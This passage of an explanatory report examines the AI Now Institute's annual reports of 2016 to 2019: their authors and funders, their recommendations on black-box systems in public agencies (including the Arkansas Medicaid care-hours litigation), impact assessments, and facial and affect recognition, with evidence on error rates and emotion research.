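# The AI Now reports of 2016 to 2019: authors, recommendations and reception

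## The four reports and the people who wrote them

The AI Now reports are four annual reports on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI), dated September 2016, October 2017, December 2018 and December 2019. The first came out of a symposium in New York. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University (NYU) that grew out of the symposium, produced the other three. All four open with a numbered list of recommendations to governments, companies and researchers, and then survey the research and events behind the list.

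The four reports cover software already in use, such as programs that help a judge set bail, screen job applicants, decide who gets a benefit or pick a face out of police camera footage. When the AI Now Institute (2017) announced the second report, its co-founder Meredith Whittaker complained that people who discuss the risks of AI tend to look to the distant future, while public institutions were already adopting systems with no agreed way to test them. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) uses "AI" broadly, for everything from early rule-based programs to deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. The recommendations can therefore apply to a fixed scoring formula in a welfare office as well as to a machine-learning model.

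Since 2019, governments and companies have taken steps that resemble the reports' recommendations. In some cases there is a record of someone using a report, but in others the resemblance is the only evidence of influence. Several of the authors also went on to work in government, which makes the reports' influence harder to judge.

### From a symposium to an institute

On 7 July 2016 the Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Economic Council held a symposium on AI with NYU's Information Law Institute. It was part of a White House initiative on preparing for the future of AI, which ran four workshops in all. The co-chairs were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft who also held a post at NYU, and Meredith Whittaker of Google, who had founded the company's Open Research Group.

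According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and then a free public programme in the evening. The organisers had chosen inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare as the four subjects. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) describes evening panels on consent to the use of data, what to do with footage from police body cameras, income gaps, and how to keep expectations of AI measured. The speakers considered the next five to ten years. Crawford told the audience that the underlying questions were who would benefit most, who would bear the risks and "who gets to decide how these systems work". Two years later the Institute's researchers were calling this problem the "accountability gap", meaning the distance between the people who build and profit from AI and the people who bear its harms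 without redress.

A second symposium followed in 2017 at the MIT Media Lab. The organisers still called themselves the "AI Now Initiative" in AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), but their programme had moved towards government. Its three themes were the state of research on bias, AI policy under President Trump, and law and basic rights.

The Institute opened formally on 15 November 2017, about four weeks after it had published the second report. In *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, NYU's engineering school, Tandon, introduced Crawford and Whittaker as new members of its faculty and listed six NYU schools and centres as partners, including law, business and data science. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined as an outside partner to help the researchers work out which communities the technology affected most. The advisory board included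 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court; Sherrilyn Ifill, head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund; Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration; and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. According to a news story excerpted on downes.ca, the board also included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the founders planned to hire just under 100 researchers. The eventual scale of the work looks modest by comparison, since the longest author list in the series has sixteen names.

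The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported the 2017 report. The available list of the Institute's early funders comes from InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs to track advocacy groups, so it deserves some caution. It names Pivotal Ventures, Microsoft Research and DeepMind as past funders alongside MacArthur. Both of the Institute's founders came from the industry it was studying, and if the list is right, the Institute also took money from that industry.

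### Authors, dates and themes

| Report | Date | Authors | Recommendations | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | September 2016 | Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker (symposium co-chairs), with a research team of Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas, Aaron Plasek and Kadija Ferryman | 8 | Inequality, labour, healthcare, ethics |
| 2017 | 18 October 2017 | Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Meredith Whittaker, Kate Crawford; editors Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas | 10 | Labour and automation; bias and inclusion; rights and liberties; ethics and governance |
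| 2018 | December 2018 | Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford (founders); Rashida Richardson (director of policy research); Jason Schultz (NYU School of Law); Roel Dobbe, Genevieve Fried, Elizabeth Kaziunas, Varoon Mathur, Sarah Myers West and Oscar Schwartz | 10 | The accountability gap; surveillance; automated decisions in government; experiments on the public; the limits of technical fixes for bias |
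| 2019 | 12 December 2019 | Back from 2018: Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz, Roel Dobbe, Genevieve Fried, Elizabeth Kaziunas, Varoon Mathur and Sarah Myers West. New in 2019: Theodora Dryer, Ben Green, Amba Kak, Erin McElroy, Andrea Nill Sánchez, Deborah Raji and Joy Lisi Rankin | 12 | Facial and affect recognition; control of workers; climate impact; movements to halt harmful AI |

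Crawford and Whittaker are the only people who worked on all four reports. Barocas was on the research team in 2016 and edited the 2017 report with Selbst. Barocas was then at Cornell, and Selbst was at Yale's Information Society Project and the research institute Data & Society. Campolo was first author in 2017 and a research assistant, with Gretchen Krueger, in 2018. All ten people on the 2018 title page except Schwartz worked on the 2019 report, along with seven others.

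The affiliations on the title pages show how close the founders were to the industry. In 2017 Whittaker listed "Google Open Research" first and Crawford listed "Microsoft Research" first, each followed by NYU and AI Now. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) reversed the order, putting the Institute first and the company last. Whittaker left Google in 2019, and that year's report no longer lists it as her affiliation. Crawford stayed at Microsoft Research. The 2018 edition is the most awkward of the three, because its introduction lists Google's work on Project Maven, a drone surveillance programme of the US Department of Defense, among the year's scandals, while Whittaker, the lead author, still gave Google as an affiliation. The eight authors besides Whittaker and Crawford in 2018 named no employer outside NYU.

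There are two versions of the author list for the 2018 report. The title page has ten names, and Richardson (2023) gives the same ten in her curriculum vitae. The citation the Institute recommends, Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, adds an eleventh, Amba Kak. The title page is the better guide to who signed the text in December 2018. The Institute may have added Kak later to credit work on the report, or someone may have copied her name from the 2019 list by mistake.

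The suggested citation also lists the names in roughly alphabetical order, which moves Whittaker from first on the title page to last. The 2019 citation is roughly alphabetical too, so the usual short form "Crawford et al." is no evidence that Crawford led the writing. For 2017, the Institute named Crawford and Whittaker as lead authors, although the title page lists them third and fourth.

### How a report was made, and whose views it gave

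Before the 2016 workshop, the organisers sent each guest primers, short overviews of what was known about AI in each of the four subject areas. The experts then debated in private, and the co-chairs and their research team wrote a report summarising the main points of the discussion, with broad recommendations.

The White House helped host the discussions behind the 2016 recommendations, and the 100 guests came from universities, companies and government. The 2016 report says that the recommendations do not reflect the views of any particular participant, host or sponsor. They were therefore never Obama administration policy, and readers cannot assume that the guests supported them.

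The October 2017 report no longer carried the disclaimer. Campolo and colleagues presented their ten recommendations as "the views and research" of the AI Now Institute, and thanked the experts at that year's symposium and workshop for informing them. Most of the text was now a review of scholarly literature, focusing on the previous twelve months.

Once the Institute had permanent staff, its own work became a third source of material. During 2018 it published *Litigating Algorithms*, a study of court cases over government algorithms; a guide to algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of what an automated system may do to people before an agency deploys it; and a toolkit for advocates. It also ran workshops on immigration data and on the origins of training datasets, and a round table in Berlin. Whittaker and colleagues could build on this work. They also drew heavily on that year's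 news of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook data, and of protests by technology workers against military and immigration contracts. They warned that the report dealt mainly with the United States, where the Institute had its staff and expertise, a limit that matters for any claim about influence abroad.

The annual symposium continued, but by then it was more a public event than a drafting session. More than 1,000 people registered for the 2018 symposium, on ethics, organising and accountability. In 2019 the founders opened with a talk on the year's opposition to AI, published as *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (AI Now Institute, 2019), and the last panel consisted of people from Amazon warehouses and the gig economy. Much of the talk reappears in *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) about two months later,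 including facial recognition, labour organising and the climate cost of AI. The summary on the report's web page begins with tenants fighting facial recognition in their buildings and students protesting against contracts with border agencies, so the framing, at least, had shifted from experts in a closed room to people who wanted a technology stopped.

The wording of the recommendations grew stronger between 2016 and 2019. The 2016 report asked its readers to "support research" on measuring the accuracy and fairness of AI systems. The 2019 report asked regulators to "ban" the use of affect recognition, software that supposedly reads emotions from the face, in important decisions. It also asked governments and businesses to "halt" facial recognition in sensitive settings.

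The 2017 report is the most academic of the four in form, a literature review with two outside editors, but its first recommendation was that core public agencies should give up "black box" systems, whose workings are closed to outside review. The four reports therefore don't quite show a steady shift from scholarship to campaigning. The recommendations began to harden in 2017, in the first report the Institute published in its own name, without a White House co-host.

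AI Now's staff also dealt with officials directly. Richardson joined the Institute in April 2018 from the ACLU's New York branch, where she had drafted legislation and lobbied for it, and she directed policy research until October 2020. By her own account, the job included technical help for government officials and policymakers as well as research. So when a city or state passed something close to an AI Now recommendation, officials there may have read the report, heard the idea from Richardson or a colleague, or got it somewhere else. Only a citation or the word of someone involved can show which.

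### After the yearly series

The series ended with the 100-page report of December 2019. The Institute replaced it with publications on single topics, some of which it had already been releasing alongside the yearly reports. That same month it published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" on New York City's task force on automated decision systems. *Regulating Biometrics*, a collection on laws for face and fingerprint data, followed in September 2020.

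The Institute returned to broad reports with a programme for policymakers in 2023, with two authors, Kak and Myers West, instead of sixteen. In a press notice collected in AI Now Institute's *The Global Battle to Regulate AI is Just Beginning*, the news site Vox found that year's report pragmatic and credited the authors' time in government. More recent work has been narrower. Heidy Khlaaf, now the Institute's chief AI scientist, published a report in April 2025 on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks, and in November 2026 the Institute released a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on the corporate structure of AI companies.

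The Institute now puts much of its effort into testimony. In May 2025 it announced that Kak had testified to a House committee against a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI rules. Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Kak and Myers West are co-executive directors of the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker is chief advisor. They are the only 2019 authors on the Institute's team list in late 2026, which does not include Crawford. The Institute has been independent since mid-2022 and is now a non-profit that is funded by foundations and takes no money from corporate donors. InfluenceWatch names the Open Society Foundations, the Ford and Mozilla foundations, the Omidyar Network and Luminate as funders of the Institute in June 2024.

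All three of AI Now's current leaders and advisers from the 2019 list have worked for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The commission's chair, Lina Khan, announced their appointments on 19 November 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers*, 2021). Whittaker became senior advisor on AI to the chair, and Kak and Myers West became senior advisors on AI. The FTC described an "informal AI Strategy Group" that would work with its chief technology officer and give advice across the agency. These were advisory posts, with no vote on the commission's decisions. Khan's announcement praised the new staff as leaders in technology and economic policy but did not mention the yearly reports, so the appointments are good evidence that she thought highly of them but weak evidence that the FTC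 used what they had written in 2018 or 2019.

Richardson also joined the FTC, but she came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a host of the 2016 symposium. She had started there in July 2021 as senior policy advisor for data and democracy. In February 2022 she became an attorney advisor in Khan's office, as her law school reported in Northeastern Law Magazine's *Richardson Moves from White House to FTC*. She lists her duties there as rulemaking, policy statements and looking for leads to investigate, which put her closer to rulemaking than the strategy group was. She left in April 2023 for the payments company Mastercard. Including Richardson, four of the sixteen people who wrote the 2019 report worked for the FTC under Khan.

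A fifth author, Genevieve Fried, went to Congress. Fried, a computer scientist who had worked on the 2018 and 2019 reports, joined the office of Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, through a fellowship scheme for technologists, according to her profile, TechCongress' *Genevieve Fried*.

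## Automated decisions in public agencies

In 2017, Campolo and colleagues called on core public agencies, in fields such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" systems. Their examples were pre-trained models, software licensed from vendors, and processes built in-house, where the use was "unreviewed or unvalidated". The wording is loose, but those two adjectives probably apply to all three examples. If they applied only to pre-trained models, Campolo and colleagues would have been asking agencies to give up all licensed software, which is hard to believe. On the more sensible reading, a black box is any system that nobody has properly checked and that outsiders cannot check, whether because its code is secret or for some other reason.

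Journalists took the recommendation more narrowly. Nextgov's *If the US Government Can't Explain AI's Decisions It Shouldn't Use It* (2017) said the recommendation was mostly about deep learning. Sample's *Computer Says No* (2017), in the Guardian, reported a call to ban black box AIs because nobody could explain their decisions. Both accounts turn a complaint about unchecked software into one about neural networks. But the software in the Institute's best-documented case was a 16-page formula for allocating hours of home care.

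### Code, test results and appeals

Someone unhappy with a black-box system might want to read its code, see its test results, or contest its decision about them. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Published code is of little use to a patient who can't get a hearing, and patients who do get one can win their appeal without anyone examining the code.

The reports' emphasis changed over the years. In 2016 Crawford and Whittaker's third recommendation called for research, including on how to notify people of automated decisions and let them object. Their fourth asked the government to make clear that two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, do not restrict research into AI accountability. The 2017 report called for an end to black box use, with public auditing and testing as the minimum. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues' fourth recommendation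 asked vendors to waive trade secrecy, the legal protection of confidential business information, and any other claim that prevents "full auditing and understanding" of software sold to governments. Buyers were to demand the waiver before signing. The 2019 report treated impact assessments as an existing tool, and its tenth recommendation asked for them to also cover climate, health and the displacement of people.

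In a WIRED article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, Crawford called for the same due process protections against algorithmic decisions as against human ones. She did not think accountability always required publishing code, since an agency could disclose information about a system and its performance without it. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues took the same position in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (April 2018). For many systems, they wrote, researchers may need only the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the method. They said vendors should at least give up secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. Eight months later the Institute was asking for full audits, perhaps because it had studied a case from Arkansas in the meantime.

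### The Arkansas care-hours case

Arkansas runs the ARChoices programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress, eat and take medicine at home. For about seventeen years, a state nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using software to set the hours instead.

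According to the Supreme Court of Arkansas in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), an algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each patient in one of 23 tiers. The department had assigned each tier a number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. A nurse who thought the tier was wrong could not change it.

By May 2016 the new method had cut hours for 47% of the people reassessed and raised them for 43%, according to figures from the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Judge*, a local newspaper report (Davis, 2018). The software redistributed care, and the people who had received the most seem to have lost the most. Most patients could now get fewer than 40 hours unless they met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe. The seven patients who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with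 everything he does, went from 56 hours to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had to stay in soiled clothing and went without food because she couldn't prepare meals.

Part of the trouble was that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the AI Now Institute's summary of a workshop with lawyers and technical experts, distinguishes a fault in the underlying framework, which missed the two conditions, from several coding mistakes in turning the framework into software. The lawyers discovered the problem with these conditions only during the lawsuit, after carefully examining the code and its documentation. Senior officials had testified that they did not understand the algorithm, according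 to *ARChoices*, a guide by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas.

The other part was policy, since the department chose how many hours went with each tier. Even without bugs, the program would have given many people fewer hours than the nurses had given them.

Neither problem decided the main rulings. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court under the Constitution's Due Process Clause and the Medicaid Act. The case docket, Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), records that the judge protected her benefits while the case ran but declined to bar the assessment tool. In his final judgment, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Jacobs won on notice but lost on "ascertainable standards", the claim that the state had no knowable rule for awarding hours. Davis's *Attorney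 fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that the department could not reduce her care until it sent her a notice that adequately explained why.

The seven patients went to state court and argued that the department had never properly told the public about the new method. Its formal notice did not mention the algorithm, and a letter to patients promised that they would "continue to receive the same services". In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven because they were likely to win on that point, and said it was not addressing the underlying merits. On 14 May 2018, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial court barred the method for every patient in the state until the department properly adopted it as a rule. The department had an emergency rule in force four days later, but the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, blocked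 that too.

Whittaker and colleagues wrote that the patients had won a ruling that the program was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The court records show only that the state failed to announce a rule and to explain a cut. They contain no judgment that the algorithm itself was unlawful.

The victories did not get rid of algorithms either. By the time the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had made a new rule and the trial court had lifted its injunction. According to the record in a later lawsuit, *Elder v. Putnam*, a nurse from a contractor, Optum, has asked the questions since January 2019, and another algorithm has sorted people into tiers. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a claim that it had wrongly cut or ended services in the same programme (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000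 to settle case*, 2023).

### Testing the due process argument

The Institute's case was roughly that agencies owe people due process, which requires reasons that a person can challenge. Because black box systems give no such reasons, the Institute held that core agencies should stop using them. It did not set this out as a formal argument.

The safest claim is that agencies owe people due process. In a class action over Idaho's Medicaid programme, a federal judge held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The duty doesn't apply to every system, though. Reisman and colleagues pointed out that some predictive policing tools forecast crime by place and don't profile individuals. People on a heavily policed street may well have a grievance, but it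 differs from Jacobs's because the software made no decision about any one of them.

Jacobs's case also supports the idea that people need reasons they can challenge, at least where the state is cutting a benefit. A Houston case supports it less strongly. The teachers' union there sued over licensed software that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. Whittaker and colleagues reported that no employee of the school district could explain or reproduce the ratings, and that the vendor fought to keep its system closed. The judge let the due process claim go to trial, and the district then settled and agreed to drop the software. The case ended before any court decided whether the teachers' rights had been violated, although Nextgov reported that a court had found a violation.

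It is harder to settle whether a black box's decisions are less explainable than a person's, because a nurse's professional judgement is not transparent either. Arkansas had brought in the software partly because federal Medicaid officials expected an objective method. When Griffen stopped its use, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, those officials said that going back to nurses' discretion was not an approved option. Whittaker and colleagues granted that individual assessors can be biased or illogical, but replied that one flawed system harms a whole population. They are right about the scale of the harm, but that doesn't show that the software's decisions are harder to explain than a nurse's. The Arkansas tiers suggest a better reply. Before the software, a patient could argue with a nurse and the nurse could change her mind, but she couldn't change a tier once the software had chosen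 it.

Even if all of this is true, the recommendation is better read as a condition on using the software than as a permanent ban. An agency could publish its tests, explain each decision, hear appeals and keep the program. The federal judge's remedy for Jacobs was a better notice. The Institute more or less accepted that agencies could keep such software in April 2018, when Reisman and colleagues restated the recommendation as an end to "unaudited" black boxes.

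The Arkansas case partly supports Crawford's view that agencies can disclose a program's performance and keep its code private. The lawyers needed the code to find the errors, but experts at the Institute's workshop thought that some of the harm in the benefits cases would have ended sooner if someone had tested the outputs at the start. Running a few dozen invented patients with cerebral palsy through the program would probably have shown that something was badly wrong. Someone would then have had to read the code to find out what.

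Most of the published objections are general. Levey and Hagemann (2017) argued against mandatory transparency in *Algorithms With Minds of Their Own*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece that appeared less than four weeks after the 2017 report and did not mention AI Now. They compared reading a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to looking for the cause of a decision in the connections of someone's brain. They wrote that disclosure would tell people little, help some of them rig the system and expose trade secrets. They wanted plain reasons for each decision, a measure of confidence, consistent procedure and an easy way to dispute the result. Levey had patented a technology that supplied the first two, which gave him some evidence that this was possible but also an interest in claiming it was.

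Like Crawford, Levey and Hagemann thought people could hold a system to account without seeing its code. They disagreed with her mainly about who should check it. Their list includes nothing for outside researchers, on whom the Institute's own scheme depends.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

Reisman and colleagues based that scheme on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have to write. It has seven steps:

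1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system. A spell-checker should fall outside it, and software that assigns school places should fall inside.
2. It lists every system it uses or plans to use, with the purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable of each.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains what it will do about them.
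4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments.
6. Anyone who thinks that the agency left out a system or assessed one badly can complain to an oversight body or go to court.
7. The agency repeats the exercise on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

The agency has to complete the first four steps before it commits to a system, however it acquires the system. Reisman and colleagues were thinking of New Orleans, where the data company Palantir's software drew less attention from the city council because the police got it for free. They also contrasted their scheme with the assessments that European data protection law requires, which companies and agencies need not publish and which involve no outside researchers.

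In Arkansas, the second step would have required the department to announce the algorithm, which would have addressed the failure that lost the state its case. But the scheme might not have caught the missing conditions. Researchers could ask for an earlier review during the comment period, but they normally get access only after deployment, when patients would already have lost hours. The test for rejecting a system is also vague. The agency has to argue that the system will do affected communities more good than harm, and it also defines what counts as good or harm. Reisman and colleagues called for the right to challenge because they saw that the process could become a box-ticking exercise. They also worried that outside auditing would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and suggested funding an independent oversight body.

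### New York City and Canada

New York City came close to requiring much more than this. In August 2017 the councillor James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. The Institute published its call to end black box use eight weeks later, so the bill did not come from the 2017 report. City officials objected that publishing the code would create security risks and let people game the systems. By December the council had removed the source code clause and every other disclosure requirement, and it passed the rest by 47 votes to 0. The law set up a task force to recommend rules.

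Whittaker and Barocas sat on the task force. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), the Institute's shadow report, describes the task force's work. The city never gave the members a list of the systems its agencies used. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor had announced the task force, its chairs admitted that they had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system or reviewed any of the city's systems. The Institute then published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. On 19 November 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio released the task force's report and created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer.

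The shadow report followed on 4 December. Its contributors wrote it before the official report came out and did not formally review that report's proposals, so it is better evidence about the process than about the result. They were also not neutral. Richardson, who edited it, had testified at council hearings on the bill and the task force, and Whittaker endorsed it as a task force member. Still, the most damaging facts, the missing list and the missing definition, came from the chairs' public testimony.

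Canada's federal government adopted a tool with the same name as the Institute's. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian version as a checklist for agencies that use algorithms. The name and date make AI Now's influence plausible. But impact assessments for privacy and the environment were much older, and Selbst, who edited the 2017 report, had already proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in his own work. Without a credit from the people who drafted the directive, the Canadian tool can only be counted as a resemblance. A checklist is also narrower than what Reisman and colleagues had proposed. *Assembling Accountability*, a later Data & Society study of what such assessments need, lists public consultation and redress among ten components, and an agency can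 fill in a form without offering either.

### US rules in 2026

The main rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, keep a human in charge and offer a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. If a vendor withholds its code, the agency may test the system by feeding it cases and observing the outputs, much as Crawford suggested in 2017. The memorandum gives outside researchers no right of access. It also doesn't apply to state governments, so it would not have covered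 the Arkansas department's care-hours software.

The New York City councillor Peter Koo introduced a bill a week after the task force's report came out. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used, what the tools are for and whether a vendor was involved. The city now has the kind of list that its task force asked for and never got, but the law does not require agencies to test the tools or hear appeals against them.

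## Facial recognition and affect recognition

In 2018 and 2019 the AI Now Institute made recommendations about facial recognition and affect recognition, two kinds of software that analyze images of faces. A camera can record a face without the person noticing, whereas the Arkansas patients knew that someone was assessing them because a nurse questioned them in person.

Facial recognition is supposed to identify a person. The software turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored ones. It may check a traveller against one passport photo or search a database of mugshots for a suspect. Affect recognition, which needs neither the person's name nor a database of known faces, is supposed to detect what a person feels or is like, for example whether a job applicant is enthusiastic or a student is bored.

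The reports class affect recognition as a kind of facial recognition, which makes the two easy to confuse. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, noted the same problem in a 2019 US poll. In the poll, 54% of people said it was unacceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how the public responds to their displays, and 15% said it was acceptable. The Partnership could not tell whether people minded advertisers knowing who they were or knowing how they felt.

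### Why the reports object to each

The main objection to facial recognition is that, when it works, it makes surveillance easier. Whittaker and colleagues pointed out that people can't easily change their faces, and that a name can lead to other records, such as a credit score or a criminal history. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had an app, developed with Amazon, that compared faces with at least 300,000 mugshots. An Amazon representative had talked about using Orlando's surveillance cameras to find a "person of interest" anywhere in the city. A more accurate program would do these things better, so improving accuracy wouldn't satisfy someone who doesn't want the police to be able to follow them around. In November 2019, Vox credited the AI Now Institute with this point in a story about activists who scanned the faces of members of Congress. The Institute lists the story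 among its press coverage.

The objection to affect recognition is that the software can't do what its makers claim. Whittaker and colleagues traced the field to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, show on the face in the same way everywhere. They saw the field as a return of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. One of their examples was the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, which considered using webcams and Microsoft's software to tell teachers what mood a class was in. They asked how a student could contest the result, which would be hard to disprove.

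The reports did not keep the two objections entirely separate. They also criticized facial recognition for making more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people, a problem engineers can work on. And even if software could read feelings, many people would not want their employer to have it. But the difference matters for policy, because better test results would weaken the main case against affect recognition while leaving the main case against facial recognition as strong or stronger.

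### What the recommendations would prohibit

In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues asked for national laws on facial recognition and affect recognition, with strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. They also wanted communities to have the right to refuse both technologies. In 2019 the AI Now Institute asked for a ban on some uses of affect recognition, a moratorium on some uses of facial recognition, and more state laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and faceprints.

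| Recommendation | What it would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, no. 2: strict regulation and a community right to refuse | Nothing by itself; only what a new law limited or a community refused | Any use that the law allowed and the community accepted |
| 2019, no. 1: ban on affect recognition in important decisions | Its use in, for example, hiring, insurance pricing, assessing patients' pain and judging students' performance | Uses with little at stake, presumably including games and market research |
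| 2019, no. 2: moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive settings | Government and business use in surveillance, policing, education and employment, among others, until the conditions are met | Presumably everyday uses such as unlocking a phone |
| 2019, no. 8: wider biometric privacy laws | Unauthorised collection and use of biometric data, by government as well as companies | Uses that people have agreed to |

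The right to refuse is the vaguest of these. Whittaker and colleagues wanted affected communities to be "the final arbiters", but did not explain who counts as a community or how it decides. Tenants might want to stop their landlord from using facial recognition, or a city might want to stop its police. Within a district, most residents might welcome cameras that a minority fears.

The ban recommended in 2019 is clearer because it comes with examples. The AI Now 2019 Report also made a broader request, asking companies to stop deploying affect recognition until the ban was in place, with no exception for minor uses. It is unclear when the moratorium would end, since nobody can say when the risks of a technology are "fully studied". Because the Institute counted affect recognition as facial recognition, the moratorium would also have stopped the police from using affect recognition on suspects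 or crowds.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 was the model for the privacy laws. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's biometric data, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that the law does not mention facial recognition, but it protects scans of "face geometry", so it almost certainly applies. The act exempts government agencies, a gap that the 2019 recommendation would close.

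A law based on consent is hard to reconcile with the Institute's other demands. In 2018 the Institute recommended a high threshold for any consent, but someone who needs a job will probably sign whatever the employer gives them. Illinois also weakened its law in 2024 by limiting each person to one award against a company, where the courts had allowed one for every scan.

### Error rates by race and sex

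The reports' best-known example of bias is the ACLU's test of Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software. The ACLU compared photos of the members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white members. The first figure can't be right, because about a fifth of Congress's 535 members were people of colour, and a 40% error rate would have produced more than 40 false matches among them. The 40% seems to be their share of the 28 false matches, which would make their error rate about 10%, against 4% for white members.

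That is still a large gap, though it comes from only 28 mistakes. The ACLU had also used the software's default setting, which accepts weaker matches than Amazon recommended for police work. Amazon told the ACLU that an unrepresentative database could skew the results. Whittaker and colleagues made the good point in reply that arrest databases are themselves unrepresentative.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that classify faces by gender, so its figures are not error rates for identifying people. They ran 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini then repeated the test with Deborah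 Raji, later an author of the 2019 AI Now report, and they found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%.

The largest test came out a week after the 2019 report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 algorithms on some 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African and East Asian faces as for white ones. They also made more false matches with women than with men. But the gap varied a lot between algorithms, and in database searches some of the most accurate showed almost no gap.

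The bias in facial recognition was real in 2019, and developers could reduce it. That should partly reassure people who object to the technology because it leads the police to the wrong person, but not people who object to constant surveillance.

### The evidence on faces and feelings

For affect recognition, the 2019 report relied on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review published that July. Its five authors work in psychology, neuroscience and computer science. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movements and emotion. They concentrated on the six most studied emotions, which are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

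Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial movement must meet before anyone can treat it as a sign of an emotion:

- **Reliability:** people make the movement when they have the emotion.
- **Specificity:** they don't make it at other times.
- **Generalisability:** the pattern holds across studies, situations and cultures.
- **Validity:** independent evidence shows that the person really has the emotion.

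They counted a rate of 70% to 90% as strong evidence for reliability or specificity, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. Their main figures for reliability come from a meta-analysis by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which pooled the results of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the face and the measure of emotion was 0.31, which is better than chance but weak.

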